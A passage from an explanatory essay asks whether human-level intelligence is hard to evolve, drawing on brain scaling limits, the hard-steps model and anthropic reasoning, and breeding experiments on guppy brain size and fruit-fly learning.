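Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem of scaling up with chess programs, which beat humans at chess but use algorithms that do not easily adapt to other tasks. They suggest that octopus or crow intelligence might be limited in a similar way, despite appearing quite general. Brains also face physical limits as they grow, which are easier to measure than the limits of their algorithms.

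One difficulty with building a larger brain is that its axons, the fibres that carry signals from one neuron to others, have to be longer, so signals take more time to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but according to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40%. If a brain became twice as long, wide and high, its longest axons would need to be about four times as wide to deliver signals as quickly as before. Each would then take up about 32 times as much space, in a brain with only eight times the volume. Myelin, a fatty insulation around many axons, eases the problem by speeding up signals.

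Larger brains have thicker axons, but not thick enough to prevent longer signal delays. Even so, the volume of white matter, which is mostly axons, grows faster with brain size than that of grey matter, which contains the main bodies of the neurons. The parts of cells that do the computing therefore take up a smaller share of a larger brain.

In larger brains, each neuron is also connected to a smaller fraction of the others. A cow's brain has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse's, so keeping that fraction the same would take about 10,000 times as many connections. Larger brains instead divide into more specialised areas, with many connections within each area and few between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks much of this specialisation is just a way of coping with size, though scientists have often taken it as a sign of intelligence.

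Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but there is a limit to how small they can be. A neuron produces its signals by opening and closing tiny channels in its membrane, and random heat motion sometimes opens one. A thick axon has so many channels that one stray opening makes no difference. Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single channel can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons, which are close to this limit, probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

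Larger brains also have less surface area per gram through which to lose heat, and they may be harder to supply with oxygen. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* argues that the human association cortex, which combines information from different parts of the brain, outgrew what its blood vessels could fully supply and so had to get some of its energy by breaking down sugar without oxygen. But the paper also links this shortage to changes that keep the cortex able to learn for longer, so the limit may also have been useful.

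### How rodents, primates and birds pack their neurons

In most mammals, neurons get larger as the brain does, so larger brains have fewer neurons per gram. When brain mass doubles from one rodent species to another, the number of neurons rises by only about 60%. At that rate, a rodent would need a brain about 30 times as heavy to have ten times as many neurons. It would need a 45 kg brain to have 100 billion neurons, the number Scientific American gives for humans, which is somewhat higher than the count cited earlier. Jon Kaas, whose group compared brain cells across primates in 2007, thinks this may be one reason why large rodents don't seem any cleverer than small ones.

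In primates, by contrast, most cortical neurons hardly get larger as the brain grows, so doubling the brain's mass roughly doubles the number of neurons. Birds pack their neurons even more tightly, which helps explain how crows and parrots can do so much with such small brains.

The contrast is the best physical evidence that some brain designs enlarge better than others. A rodent's brain works well for a rodent, but enlarging it would be an extremely inefficient way to reach human numbers of neurons. It is less clear that rodents lack smaller neurons because they are hard to evolve. A few extra neurons may be worth little to an animal with a small brain and a short life. If so, the packing rule persists because changing it would bring little benefit.

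Birds, like primates, fit many neurons into a small space, so the primate solution is not unique. This counts against the extreme form of Hard Intelligence, at least for this part of the design. It does not show whether evolution can easily organise many neurons into something that reasons as humans do.

### Energy use in the regions that expanded most

A brain's organisation may also affect how much energy it needs. For *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition*, Castrillon, Epp and colleagues (2023) scanned 30 people, measuring glucose use and brain activity at the same time. They compared the glucose use of about 12,000 small patches of cortex with each patch's functional connectivity, meaning how closely its activity rose and fell with that of the others. Better-connected patches used more glucose. They then looked for regions that used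 more glucose than expected from their connectivity.

Networks joining the frontal and parietal parts of the cortex used up to 67% more energy for signalling than the networks for movement and the senses. Castrillon and colleagues attribute the difference to neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that slowly adjust how neurons respond to faster signals. The regions that use more energy have more receptors for these chemicals and are involved in memory and reading.

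Brain regions that have expanded most in humans compared with chimpanzees tended to use more energy for their connectivity, but the correlation was weak (0.30), with expansion accounting for about 9% of the variation between regions. It was barely statistically significant, and narrowly missed the usual threshold when the researchers removed outliers. They also found that the human brain as a whole uses about as much energy as expected for a mammal brain of its size. Across the ten mammals they compared, larger brains use modestly less energy per gram. If that trend continued far beyond the data, the imaginary 45-kg rodent brain would use about 20 times as much energy as a human one.

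According to an article about the study in The Conversation, the brain's energy use rose at an accelerating rate during human evolution, as its more energy-intensive parts expanded fastest. That is possible, but Castrillon and colleagues scanned only humans. The same regions may use just as much energy relative to their connectivity in chimpanzees. If so, humans have more of this energy-intensive tissue but did not evolve a more energy-intensive way of using it.

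Other scans only partly agree. Shokri-Kojori, Tomasi and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence between cerebral glucose metabolism and BOLD reveals relative power and cost*, had already found that frontoparietal networks use the most energy relative to their activity. But Tüchler, Falb and colleagues (2026), in *Network-specific metabolic cost of functional connectivity in the human brain*, found the highest energy use in the default mode network, which is most active when people are not concentrating on a task. Networks for movement and touch ranked in the middle, and fronto-temporal networks ranked lowest. This doesn't directly conflict with the result from Castrillon and colleagues, who looked for regions above the overall trend, because Tüchler and colleagues measured how much glucose use changes when connectivity changes. But the ranking depends on the measure, so it is too early to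 treat connections that use a lot of energy as a general feature of the regions that make humans intelligent.

### Limits of neurons and limits of intelligence

These physical limits apply to living cells inside a skull and may not apply to intelligence in general. Engineers who reach the limits of one kind of chip can redesign it with different technology, but evolution has to keep modifying parts that animals inherited half a billion years ago. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares this to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts.

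The reply is right about the numbers, but some of the principles behind them apply to any machine. A machine with unreliable parts needs more energy or more parts to give reliable results, and signals take longer to cross a larger machine. How soon these problems become serious depends on the material. Laughlin doubts that even neurons face a hard limit, and expects each addition to a brain to bring a smaller improvement than the last. Using more energy for a smaller improvement lowers the payoff of a larger brain, so much of the physical evidence fits the low-payoff explanation at least as well as it fits design difficulty.

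Fitness valleys don't depend on what a brain is made of, so they can trap any search that makes small changes and keeps only the ones that help immediately. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, suggests that AI researchers risk getting stuck in a similar way when they follow trends and refine existing models instead of exploring new ones. Measuring axons and scanning brains can't show whether valleys separate the workable designs for intelligence, because both methods examine only designs that evolution has found.

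## What Earth's timeline and our own existence can show

Evolution has produced human-level intelligence at least once, about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed. Workable designs could still be extremely scarce, despite this apparent evidence to the contrary, because a planet where intelligence never evolves has no one on it to notice. Even if only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 produces a civilisation, every civilisation will find that its own planet did. This kind of bias, where only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them, is called an observation selection effect.

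In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) imagined wheat disappearing from a barn, with mice and rats equally likely to be the culprits. Someone sets a mousetrap and catches a mouse. Unless mice were very rare, the catch doesn't change the odds, because the trap is too small for a rat and would have caught a mouse whichever animal was eating the wheat. Evidence normally favours whichever theory made it more probable, and here neither did. Carter thought that we can learn equally little from life on Earth about how common life is, since the first planet we could examine was bound to have life on it.

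A trait's existence is stronger evidence about how hard it is to evolve when our own existence didn't depend on it. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Humans would be here whether or not bats and dolphins had evolved sonar, so its existence is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve.

### Carter's coincidence

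Carter thought that when we evolved might be more informative than the fact that we evolved at all. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and the Sun shines steadily for about 10 billion. These times differ by a factor of only two or three, even though the first depends on the complexity of living things and the second on the weakness of gravity.

Carter then asked how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, if a planet stayed habitable indefinitely. The answer could be far less than the Sun's lifetime, about the same or far more. He set aside the second possibility because two unrelated processes would seldom take about the same time. If the average were far less, we would expect intelligence to have evolved when Earth was much younger, and he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. If the average were far more,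 intelligence could appear only on planets where evolution went unusually fast. On most of those it would appear fairly late, because extreme luck is rarer than moderate luck. This matches Earth's history, so Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are exceedingly rare.

In *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), Whitmire tested how often unrelated timescales coincide. Of about 3,000 kinds of radioactive nucleus, only 38 have half-lives between 0.1 and 10 years. Across three such comparisons, matches occurred about 2.6% of the time. This supports Carter's decision to ignore the middle case, provided that the two timescales are independent. Half-lives can't show whether the pace of evolution is independent of the planet's history, which Carter's critics later disputed.

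### Why hard steps look alike

Carter treated evolution as a series of essential steps. Easy steps happen almost as soon as they can, so the odds that intelligence evolves depend only on the hard steps, each expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) recounts that Carter's candidates for hard steps were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

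We can't identify the hard steps by how long they took. The economist Robin Hanson shows why with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Each person has an hour to open five combination locks, one after another, by trying numbers at random without remembering which have failed. The locks have one to five dials. Nearly everyone runs out of time, and we hear only about the people who succeed.

| Lock | Average time with no deadline | Average time among successes |
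|---|---|---|
| One dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left at the end | | 14 minutes |

The five-dial lock is ten times as hard as the four-dial lock, yet the people who succeed take about the same time to open either one, because anyone who took much longer ran out of time and isn't counted. The same would be roughly true of a lock that takes a million years to open on average.

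The mathematics is short. Suppose that each hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening per billion years once the previous step is complete. The chance that a single step happens by time t is about λt. Two steps must both happen, and in the right order, which halves the chance to λ1 × λ2 × t^2 / 2. For n steps the chance is about

λ1 × λ2 × … × λn × t^n / n!

so it is proportional to t^n. Now consider only the planets that complete all n steps within the habitable period T. The share of them that finish by an earlier time t is (t/T)^n. The λs cancel, and with them all information about how hard the steps were.

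If three steps would each take 100 billion years on average, about one planet in 34,000 completes them within a habitable period of 5.6 billion years. If each would take a trillion years, about one in 34 million does. In both cases, the successful planets finish after an average of 4.2 billion years. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives the general rule that step m of n happens on average at m × T / (n + 1), where T is the length of the habitable period. Hard steps therefore tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the habitable period.

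### How many hard steps the dates allow

This rule lets us estimate the number of hard steps from the time that remains. Carter assumed that Earth would be habitable for 10 billion years and concluded that there were one or two. According to later models, rising heat or a shortage of carbon dioxide will probably end most life on Earth in 1 to 2 billion years, long before the Sun burns out. Humans therefore arrived later in the habitable period than Carter had thought, which points to more hard steps. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) raised the estimate accordingly.

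Shulman and Bostrom cite a calculation by Hanson that assumes seven hard steps and about 1.1 billion habitable years remaining. If humans took 4.5 billion of 5.6 billion habitable years to appear, about one in five planets that complete all seven steps in time would finish at least as early as Earth, since (4.5/5.6)^7 is about 0.216. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of steps. Its last column gives the relative probability of finishing close to 4.5 billion years, which is proportional to n × (4.5/5.6)^(n−1) for n steps and scaled so that the value for five steps is 1.

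| Hard steps | Average finish (billion years) | Chance of finishing by 4.5 billion years | Fit to Earth's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 0.013 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Shulman and Bostrom treat seven hard steps as roughly the upper limit. The table suggests a looser limit, since seven steps fit Earth's date almost as well as five do, and ten fit better than one. Dozens of hard steps fit badly, and hundreds can be ruled out. Luck therefore can't have helped evolution along at every stage, but extreme luck is still possible, because a single step could be so hard that only one planet in 10^1000 gets past it.

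The model also assumes that steps are permanent. But an asteroid might wipe out every organism with some innovation, and evolution would have to start that step again. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extended Carter's model to include such setbacks, which other researchers had proposed as an alternative explanation for why intelligence arrived late. Shulman and Bostrom point out that setbacks would make Carter's model underestimate the number of hard steps, because innovations would seldom last on planets where evolution took a long time. They think the error is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe.

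Dead ends are harder to detect. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but few kinds can develop into anything like a human brain. If the first kind to appear fills the available niches, most planets will be stuck with one that can't. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would make intelligence rare without changing when it evolves on the planets that do produce it.

### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

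Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on how one resolves a dispute in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. The dispute is over how probable you should then think heads is.

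Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in a reference class, which here is everyone God created. If the coin landed heads, all of them are in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% are. If you find yourself in one of those rooms, heads is therefore 100 times as probable as tails, with a probability of 100/101.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories in which more observers exist. Before you look at your room number, tails is 100 times as probable as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

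The two rules also give different answers about evolution. If the reference class is all evolved civilisations, the Self-Sampling Assumption leaves the odds that intelligence evolves easily unchanged, because every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, however unlikely that was. Under this assumption, we can still learn from traits that a civilisation doesn't need. If sonar evolves either on 1% of planets with civilisations or on all of them, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the second theory against the first by 100. The intelligence of animals outside the human line, such as octopuses, is evidence of this kind.

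By contrast, the Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours easy evolution. If intelligence evolves on most life-bearing planets, there are about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as if it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Someone who first thought the two theories equally likely should therefore consider easy evolution 10^1000 times as probable. Shulman and Bostrom add that even if the biological evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable, this person should still happily risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting that hard evolution is false.

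This rule favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, but only up to a point. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, few civilisations would be on a planet as old as ours, and aliens might have settled Earth before humans could evolve. The rule may therefore favour the view that planets usually take several billion years to produce intelligence, but do so fairly reliably.

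Many people will distrust a rule that biological evidence can hardly ever outweigh. Strangely, the rule also requires anyone who gives even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain that it is real. The Self-Sampling Assumption has a different weakness, because there is no agreed way to choose the reference class. If the class included every animal that can observe anything, humans would be a larger share of it where intelligence evolved easily, and our existence would be evidence for easy evolution after all.

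A related dispute concerns the origin of life. Carter argued that life on Earth is uninformative because we already know it exists, so he gave it a probability of 1 under every theory. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes Whitmire's objection that scientists often test theories against known facts, and should do so by asking how probable each theory made the fact beforehand. On that view, life on Earth favours theories in which life starts easily. This works if the question was always about Earth in particular. But we ask about Earth only because we live here, and in a large enough universe someone would be asking about some planet whichever theory was true. Whitmire's objection therefore still requires choosing between the two assumptions.

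### Waiting for oxygen

Carter had rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he saw no reason why it would then have taken so long to appear on Earth. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that geology provides several. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that each major innovation appeared fairly soon after the planet became suitable for it.

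Oxygen is the main example Mills and colleagues give. The early atmosphere had almost none until microbes that release it through photosynthesis changed the planet's chemistry. Judging by the highest human settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88%. They estimate that the air reliably reached such levels only 420 to 400 million years ago. If so, humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% or so of its history, which would explain why we arrived late.

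They also question whether events that seem to have happened only once were improbable. Their candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. An innovation may have evolved several times but left only one surviving line, or the first lineage to evolve it may have prevented others from doing so. Photosynthesis in plants and algae shows how easily evidence of a second origin could disappear. Their photosynthetic machinery descends from bacteria that an ancestral cell took in over a billion years ago, and biologists long believed that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar machinery independently, about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody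 would have recognised its fossils as a second case.

Mills and colleagues say their alternative to the hard-steps model does not disprove it. Their account also requires that the changes in the planet were likely. If the rise in oxygen was a fluke, there was still a hard step, though a geological one.

### Replies to the oxygen account

In the blog post *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson (2025) grants that any single innovation might have waited for the right conditions, but thinks this doesn't explain the timing of the major changes in the history of life. These changes are roughly evenly spaced, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps would produce this pattern, but a series of environmental delays would do so only by coincidence.

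The spacing of the five candidate steps is weak evidence for the hard-steps model. They are 0.84 billion years apart on average, close to the 0.93 billion that the model predicts for five hard steps in 5.6 billion years. However, researchers chose some of the candidates partly because they were well spaced. Watson, for instance, rules out clusters of early events because the model does not allow them. The origin of life and *Homo sapiens* are also the only steps that appear on all eight published lists that Mills and colleagues compared.

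Hanson also thinks the apparent absence of aliens shows that very few planets produce civilisations that spread through space. If reaching our stage is easy, something must later stop nearly all civilisations from spreading. Mills and colleagues anticipate this argument and respond that most people who search for alien signals are not puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little of the sky.

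Watson combines the two accounts. He suggests that photosynthesis producing oxygen, and probably complex cells, were hard steps, but that each took hundreds of millions of years to transform the planet before the next step could happen. If these delays add up to Δ, the average date of the last step becomes

(n × T + Δ) / (n + 1)

If Earth is habitable for 5.7 billion years and humans arrived 80% of the way through that period, the original model fits best with four hard steps. Adding delays of 1.5 billion years reduces the number to two or three, one of which is the origin of humans. Watson accepts that an account without hard steps is also defensible.

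He counts humans as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Our late arrival is very hard to explain by oxygen alone, because by Mills and colleagues' own dates the air had been suitable for about 400 million years before humans appeared. They think other conditions, such as temperature and nutrient supply, probably mattered too, but they do not show that any of these became suitable only recently.

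The oxygen dates also limit how many hard steps could have come after the air became suitable. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in 1.1 billion years, we arrived after about 27% of it. The chance of completing one hard step that early is 0.27, compared with 0.07 for two and about 0.02 for three. Several hard steps between the first land animals and humans would therefore be surprising, but one would not.

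The dispute remained open in 2026. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) repeats Carter's warning that when life appeared on Earth may reflect a selection effect, so it can't be used to infer the rate at which life arises. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that an earlier, more elaborate model depends on an assumption about how evolution proceeds that Mills and colleagues have criticised.

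Telescopes may help settle part of this disagreement. Planets where life maintains oxygen-rich air should be very rare if Watson is right, but common among Earth-like planets that are old enough if Mills and colleagues are right. Oxygen can also build up without life, so Watson recommends looking for it together with methane, because the two gases seldom last together unless something keeps replacing them. A discovery would show how easily photosynthesis evolves, but would reveal very little about brains.

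### Weak selection and scarce designs

Even if Carter is right that the origin of human-level intelligence was a hard step, that wouldn't show that workable designs are scarce. A hard step is only a step with a low rate, and the rate can be low because suitable variants seldom arise or because they seldom spread. In the earlier example of scarce designs, a population of 10,000 waited 2.5 billion generations for a variant with a 1% advantage. It would wait about as long for a variant that arises a million times as often but lowers fitness by 0.025%, and the cause would then be a low payoff. The dates don't even show how low the rate was, because among planets where the step happens in time, its typical date is about the same whether the rate is low or far lower.

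Carter's own explanation for slow steps is closer to low payoff than to difficulty of design. He calculated that selection of about 1% could produce major changes in a few thousand generations, which for humans is less than 100,000 years. By his estimate, evolution took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have under strong, steady selection for the final result. He attributed the delay to changing conditions, which meant that selection was usually absent or pushed in some other direction. In his model, the rate of a step depends on how consistently it is useful. Even a crude eye is useful almost everywhere, so eyes evolve quickly. Wings have evolved in only a few lineages, which suggests a much lower rate.

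This calculation doesn't prove that weak selection caused the delay. It treats mutations as independent and lets selection work on all of them at once, so it leaves out fitness valleys. If reaching human intelligence required crossing one, even strong selection for cleverer animals might have had little effect for a very long time.

The Self-Indication Assumption can't distinguish between the two explanations either. It favours whatever makes observers common, which could be a high fitness payoff or a plentiful supply of designs. The oxygen account has the same limitation, since a planet can be suitable for humans for 400 million years while its animals have no use for greater intelligence or no way to evolve it. To distinguish between the explanations, biologists need to know what happens to brains when greater intelligence starts or stops improving fitness.

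## How brains respond when selection changes

Biologists can rarely observe intelligence beginning to raise fitness in the wild, but a breeder can create this condition by letting only the largest-brained animals, or the quickest learners, have young. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* explains how such experiments can help show whether intelligence is rare because it is hard to design or because it brings too little fitness benefit. Selective breeding should have little effect if variants that enlarge the brain or improve learning are scarce. If these variants are common but have drawbacks, breeding should work quickly and leave the animals worse off in some other way.

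Breeders predict the result of such an experiment with a short equation:

change in one generation = h² × S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, and h², the heritability, is roughly the share of that difference their young inherit. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) puts h² for brain size in guppies at about 0.63, so parents with brains 5% larger than average should have young with brains about 3% larger. If all guppies carried the same genetic variants, h² would be zero and selective breeding would not change brain size. Unlike the formula for how often new variants become established, this one doesn't involve waiting for mutations, because breeding selects among variants the population already has.

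### Guppies bred for larger brains

In 2011 Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their co-workers began breeding guppies, small fish from Trinidad, for larger and smaller brains. They started with three separate groups of 75 pairs each. Since they could weigh a brain only by killing the fish, they let every pair breed first. From each group they then kept the young of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their body length and of the 15 pairs with the smallest. They repeated this in each generation, which produced three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones.

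Brain size responded quickly to selection in guppies. After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were 9.0% larger than in the small-brained lines for females and 7.7% larger for males, according to *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*. By the fifth generation the gap was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons. These figures measure the gap between lines selected in opposite directions, so if both changed equally fast, brains in the large-brained lines had grown by only about 7% by the fifth generation.

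To test whether the larger brains were useful, the researchers trained each female to expect food beside a card with either two symbols or four. They then showed both cards without food and recorded which one each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often. Healy and Rowe questioned this result too, suggesting that small-brained fish might have eaten less during training, or that large-brained fish might simply like the number four. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that the fish had no other food and all of them ate, and that untrained fish from the same lines did not prefer four. Both replies are convincing. Large-brained males also learned a maze faster when the reward was a female, and several different tests now favour the large-brained lines.

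The larger brains also had drawbacks. The large-brained fish developed smaller guts and had fewer young, much as the expensive brain hypothesis predicts. Later studies of the same breeding lines found slower growth in young fish and a weaker innate immune response, the body's general defence against infection. Leslie Aiello, who proposed the trade-off between brain and gut, told National Geographic in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted to see similar work in mammals such as mice.

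### What a larger brain was worth to a guppy

Kotrschal and Buechel's group tested survival in six artificial streams, each stocked with about 800 adult guppies, half from the large-brained lines and half from the small-brained ones. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies in Trinidad. Thirteen weeks later, 50.2% of the large-brained females and 43.6% of the small-brained females were alive. Survival did not clearly differ between large-brained males (38.3%) and small-brained males (40.0%). The researchers suspect that large-brained males gained nothing because they are also more colourful, which makes them easier for a predator to see.

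In a rough calculation that assumes the same risk every week, a female would survive about 16 weeks on average with a small brain and 19 with a large one. A large-brained female could then bear about a sixth fewer young per week and still leave as many over her life. In a stream with no predator, any reduction in births would leave her with fewer young over her life.

The large-brained fish probably did better in the streams than they would in the wild, because the researchers fed them every day. A wild guppy with a larger brain may have to spend more time looking for food to fuel it, which exposes the fish to more predators.

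In safe tanks with plenty of food, a large brain shortened life. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept fish from both sets of lines alone until they died. The large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average and the small-brained ones 1,274. The researchers think large-brained fish may put less energy into repairing their bodies, though they had not yet measured metabolic rate or cell damage. The result fits with the longer lives of large-brained mammals if most wild animals die of causes a clever animal can avoid, such as predators and food shortages. The tanks had neither, so the fish had the drawback of a large brain without that benefit.

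### Guppy results that did not fit

In *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size*, Fong, Rogell and colleagues (2021) bred guppies for a large or small telencephalon, a region at the front of the brain that is important for learning and memory. After four generations, the telencephalon was about 10% larger in the large lines than in the small lines, and no other brain region had changed detectably. Females in the two sets of lines had similar numbers of young in their first litters.

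That doesn't fit the expectation that every gain in intelligence brings a visible disadvantage. Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2025) also found a benefit in *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*. They released groups of eight guppies into a Y-shaped maze with a model pike cichlid in one arm. On average, most of the group reached the safe arm in 50 seconds in the large-telencephalon lines and 75 seconds in the small-telencephalon lines, although both chose the safe arm about equally often.

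The trade-off may have been too small to detect. Enlarging one region by 10% adds much less tissue than enlarging the whole brain by 10%, and a first litter is only part of a female's lifetime output. Fong and colleagues suggest that enlarging only the useful region may make an animal cleverer with little trade-off. If they are right, the low-payoff explanation is somewhat weaker, because evolution could often avoid the larger trade-offs of enlarging the whole brain.

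Results from the wild are even messier. In 2008 and 2009, biologists moved guppies from a river with pike cichlids to four streams without them. Mitchell, Vega-Trejo and Kotrschal (*Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases*, 2020) examined the guppies' descendants eight or nine years later, after roughly 15 generations. They expected smaller brains, because intelligence should matter less without the predator. They first bred the fish in the laboratory for at least two generations, so that any difference would be inherited.

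| Stream | Brain size compared with the source population |
|---|---|
| Upper Lalaja | 12.5% larger |
| Lower Lalaja | 12.3% larger |
| Taylor | 6.3% larger (not statistically significant) |
| Caigul | 1.9% smaller (not statistically significant) |

Mitchell and his co-authors conclude that selection on brain size was weak or inconsistent in the new streams. They tentatively suggest that food was plentiful while the populations were still small, so fish could more easily support a large brain. The two streams where brain size increased most were also the slowest to fill up with fish. Earlier studies comparing natural streams had variously linked predators to larger brains, smaller brains or neither. In a later experiment, *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, predators had no consistent effect on relative brain size. Among the survivors, small females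 had relatively small brains and large females had relatively large ones.

Brains changed by 12% in about 15 generations without selective breeding, so these findings don't support the idea that variants are scarce. But they mean that nobody can yet say reliably when a larger brain increases fitness, even in the best-studied fish.

### Fruit flies bred to learn

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies for learning, without regard to brain size. They gave the flies two places to lay eggs, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice, and added bitter quinine to one. Flies can't smell quinine, so they had to taste it and connect the bitterness with the fruit. Three hours later, Mery and Kawecki offered both juices again, this time without quinine. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the juice that had not been bitter. They also switched which fruit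 was bitter each generation, so an inborn liking for orange or pineapple would not help.

At the start, the flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within about two dozen generations, which is a year or two for flies, every selected population learned well. Flies from unselected populations needed more training to reach similar scores, and they had lost most of their preference after an hour, whereas the selected flies still had some after three hours.

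The selected flies were also better at learning that an airborne smell meant a violent shaking, and they remembered it better 24 hours later. Selection on one narrow task involving fruit had improved a fairly general ability to connect smells with unpleasant events, which is more than one might expect from a brain with so few cells. However, Kawecki also reports that an attempt to breed flies that were better at avoiding a smell paired with shaking produced no improvement, so useful variants are not equally available for every task.

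The drawbacks showed up when food was short. Mery and Kawecki put larvae in vials with competitors from a white-eyed strain and too little food. Unselected flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, and fast-learning flies about 55% in theirs. Unselected flies therefore outnumbered their competitors by four to one and fast learners by only about 1.2 to one, a threefold difference in competitive success. Crosses between the selected populations ruled out inbreeding as the cause. In a wild population that often ran short of food, a handicap of that size would quickly remove the variants for fast learning.

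Fast-learning flies also lived shorter lives than unselected ones, by 15% for females and 10% for males. Kawecki thinks this matters little in the wild, where flies seldom grow old.

Selection in the other direction showed the same trade-off. Flies bred to grow on very poor food became worse learners. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. Because the trade-off appeared in both directions, it is hard to explain away as an accident of one experiment.

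With ample food and no competition, fast learners were as likely as other flies to survive from egg to adult, grew as quickly, and laid as many eggs when young. Researchers who measured only those things would have concluded that better learning had no drawback. Comfortable conditions can therefore hide a serious drawback, just as guppy tanks without predators hide the benefit of being able to escape one.

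### Other insects, and a bird

Evidence from other insects is more mixed. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026) reports that cabbage white butterflies that learn better may lay fewer eggs, and bumblebees that learn better may live shorter lives. Bumblebee workers rarely reproduce, so a worker's early death matters mainly because the colony loses the food she would have collected. Lisa Evans and Karen Smith, who led the bumblebee study, concluded that better learning does not necessarily help a bee or its colony forage.

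Fast learning had almost no detectable drawbacks in a parasitoid wasp, which lays its eggs in other insects. *What are the costs of learning?* compared wasps bred for fast learning with unselected ones and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves, body size or number of eggs. But when the researchers stopped selecting, learning ability gradually fell back towards its original level, and it fell faster than in wasps still under weak selection. The fast learners therefore had some disadvantage, perhaps one too small to detect by counting eggs.

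Sometimes intelligence harms an animal mainly through the behaviour it produces, rather than the energy it uses. Psychologists at the University of Exeter tested how quickly pheasant chicks could unlearn an association and learn its opposite. The chicks that did this faster were less likely to survive. According to Nautilus, the researchers' best guess is that food on the managed land was easy to find at feeders, so a bird that kept trying alternatives walked further and met more predators for no benefit.

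### Brains that shrink when they pay less

If brains take a lot of energy to maintain, they should get smaller when an animal has less use for them, as they have in domestic mammals. People have fed pigs and kept predators away from them for some 10,000 years, and pigs now have brains about a third smaller than those of wild boar of the same weight. Song and van Schaik cite domestication, along with the fish experiments, as evidence that animals carry dormant genetic variation in brain size.

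People also bred these animals to be tame, and a less fearful animal may have a smaller brain for that reason alone, so saving energy may not fully explain the shrinkage. Animals that go wild again don't usually regain the lost brain tissue, but mink are an exception. Dina Dechmann and her co-workers measured skulls from Poland and found that mink descended from fur-farm escapees had regained much of the brain volume their captive ancestors had lost.

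Islands without large predators offer a similar test over a much longer time. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats and sheep, lived on Majorca and Minorca for millions of years. The palaeontologists Meike Köhler and Salvador Moyà-Solà estimated that its brain was about half the size of a mainland relative's at the same body weight. Its eyes were also small, so part of the loss was probably in vision rather than problem-solving.

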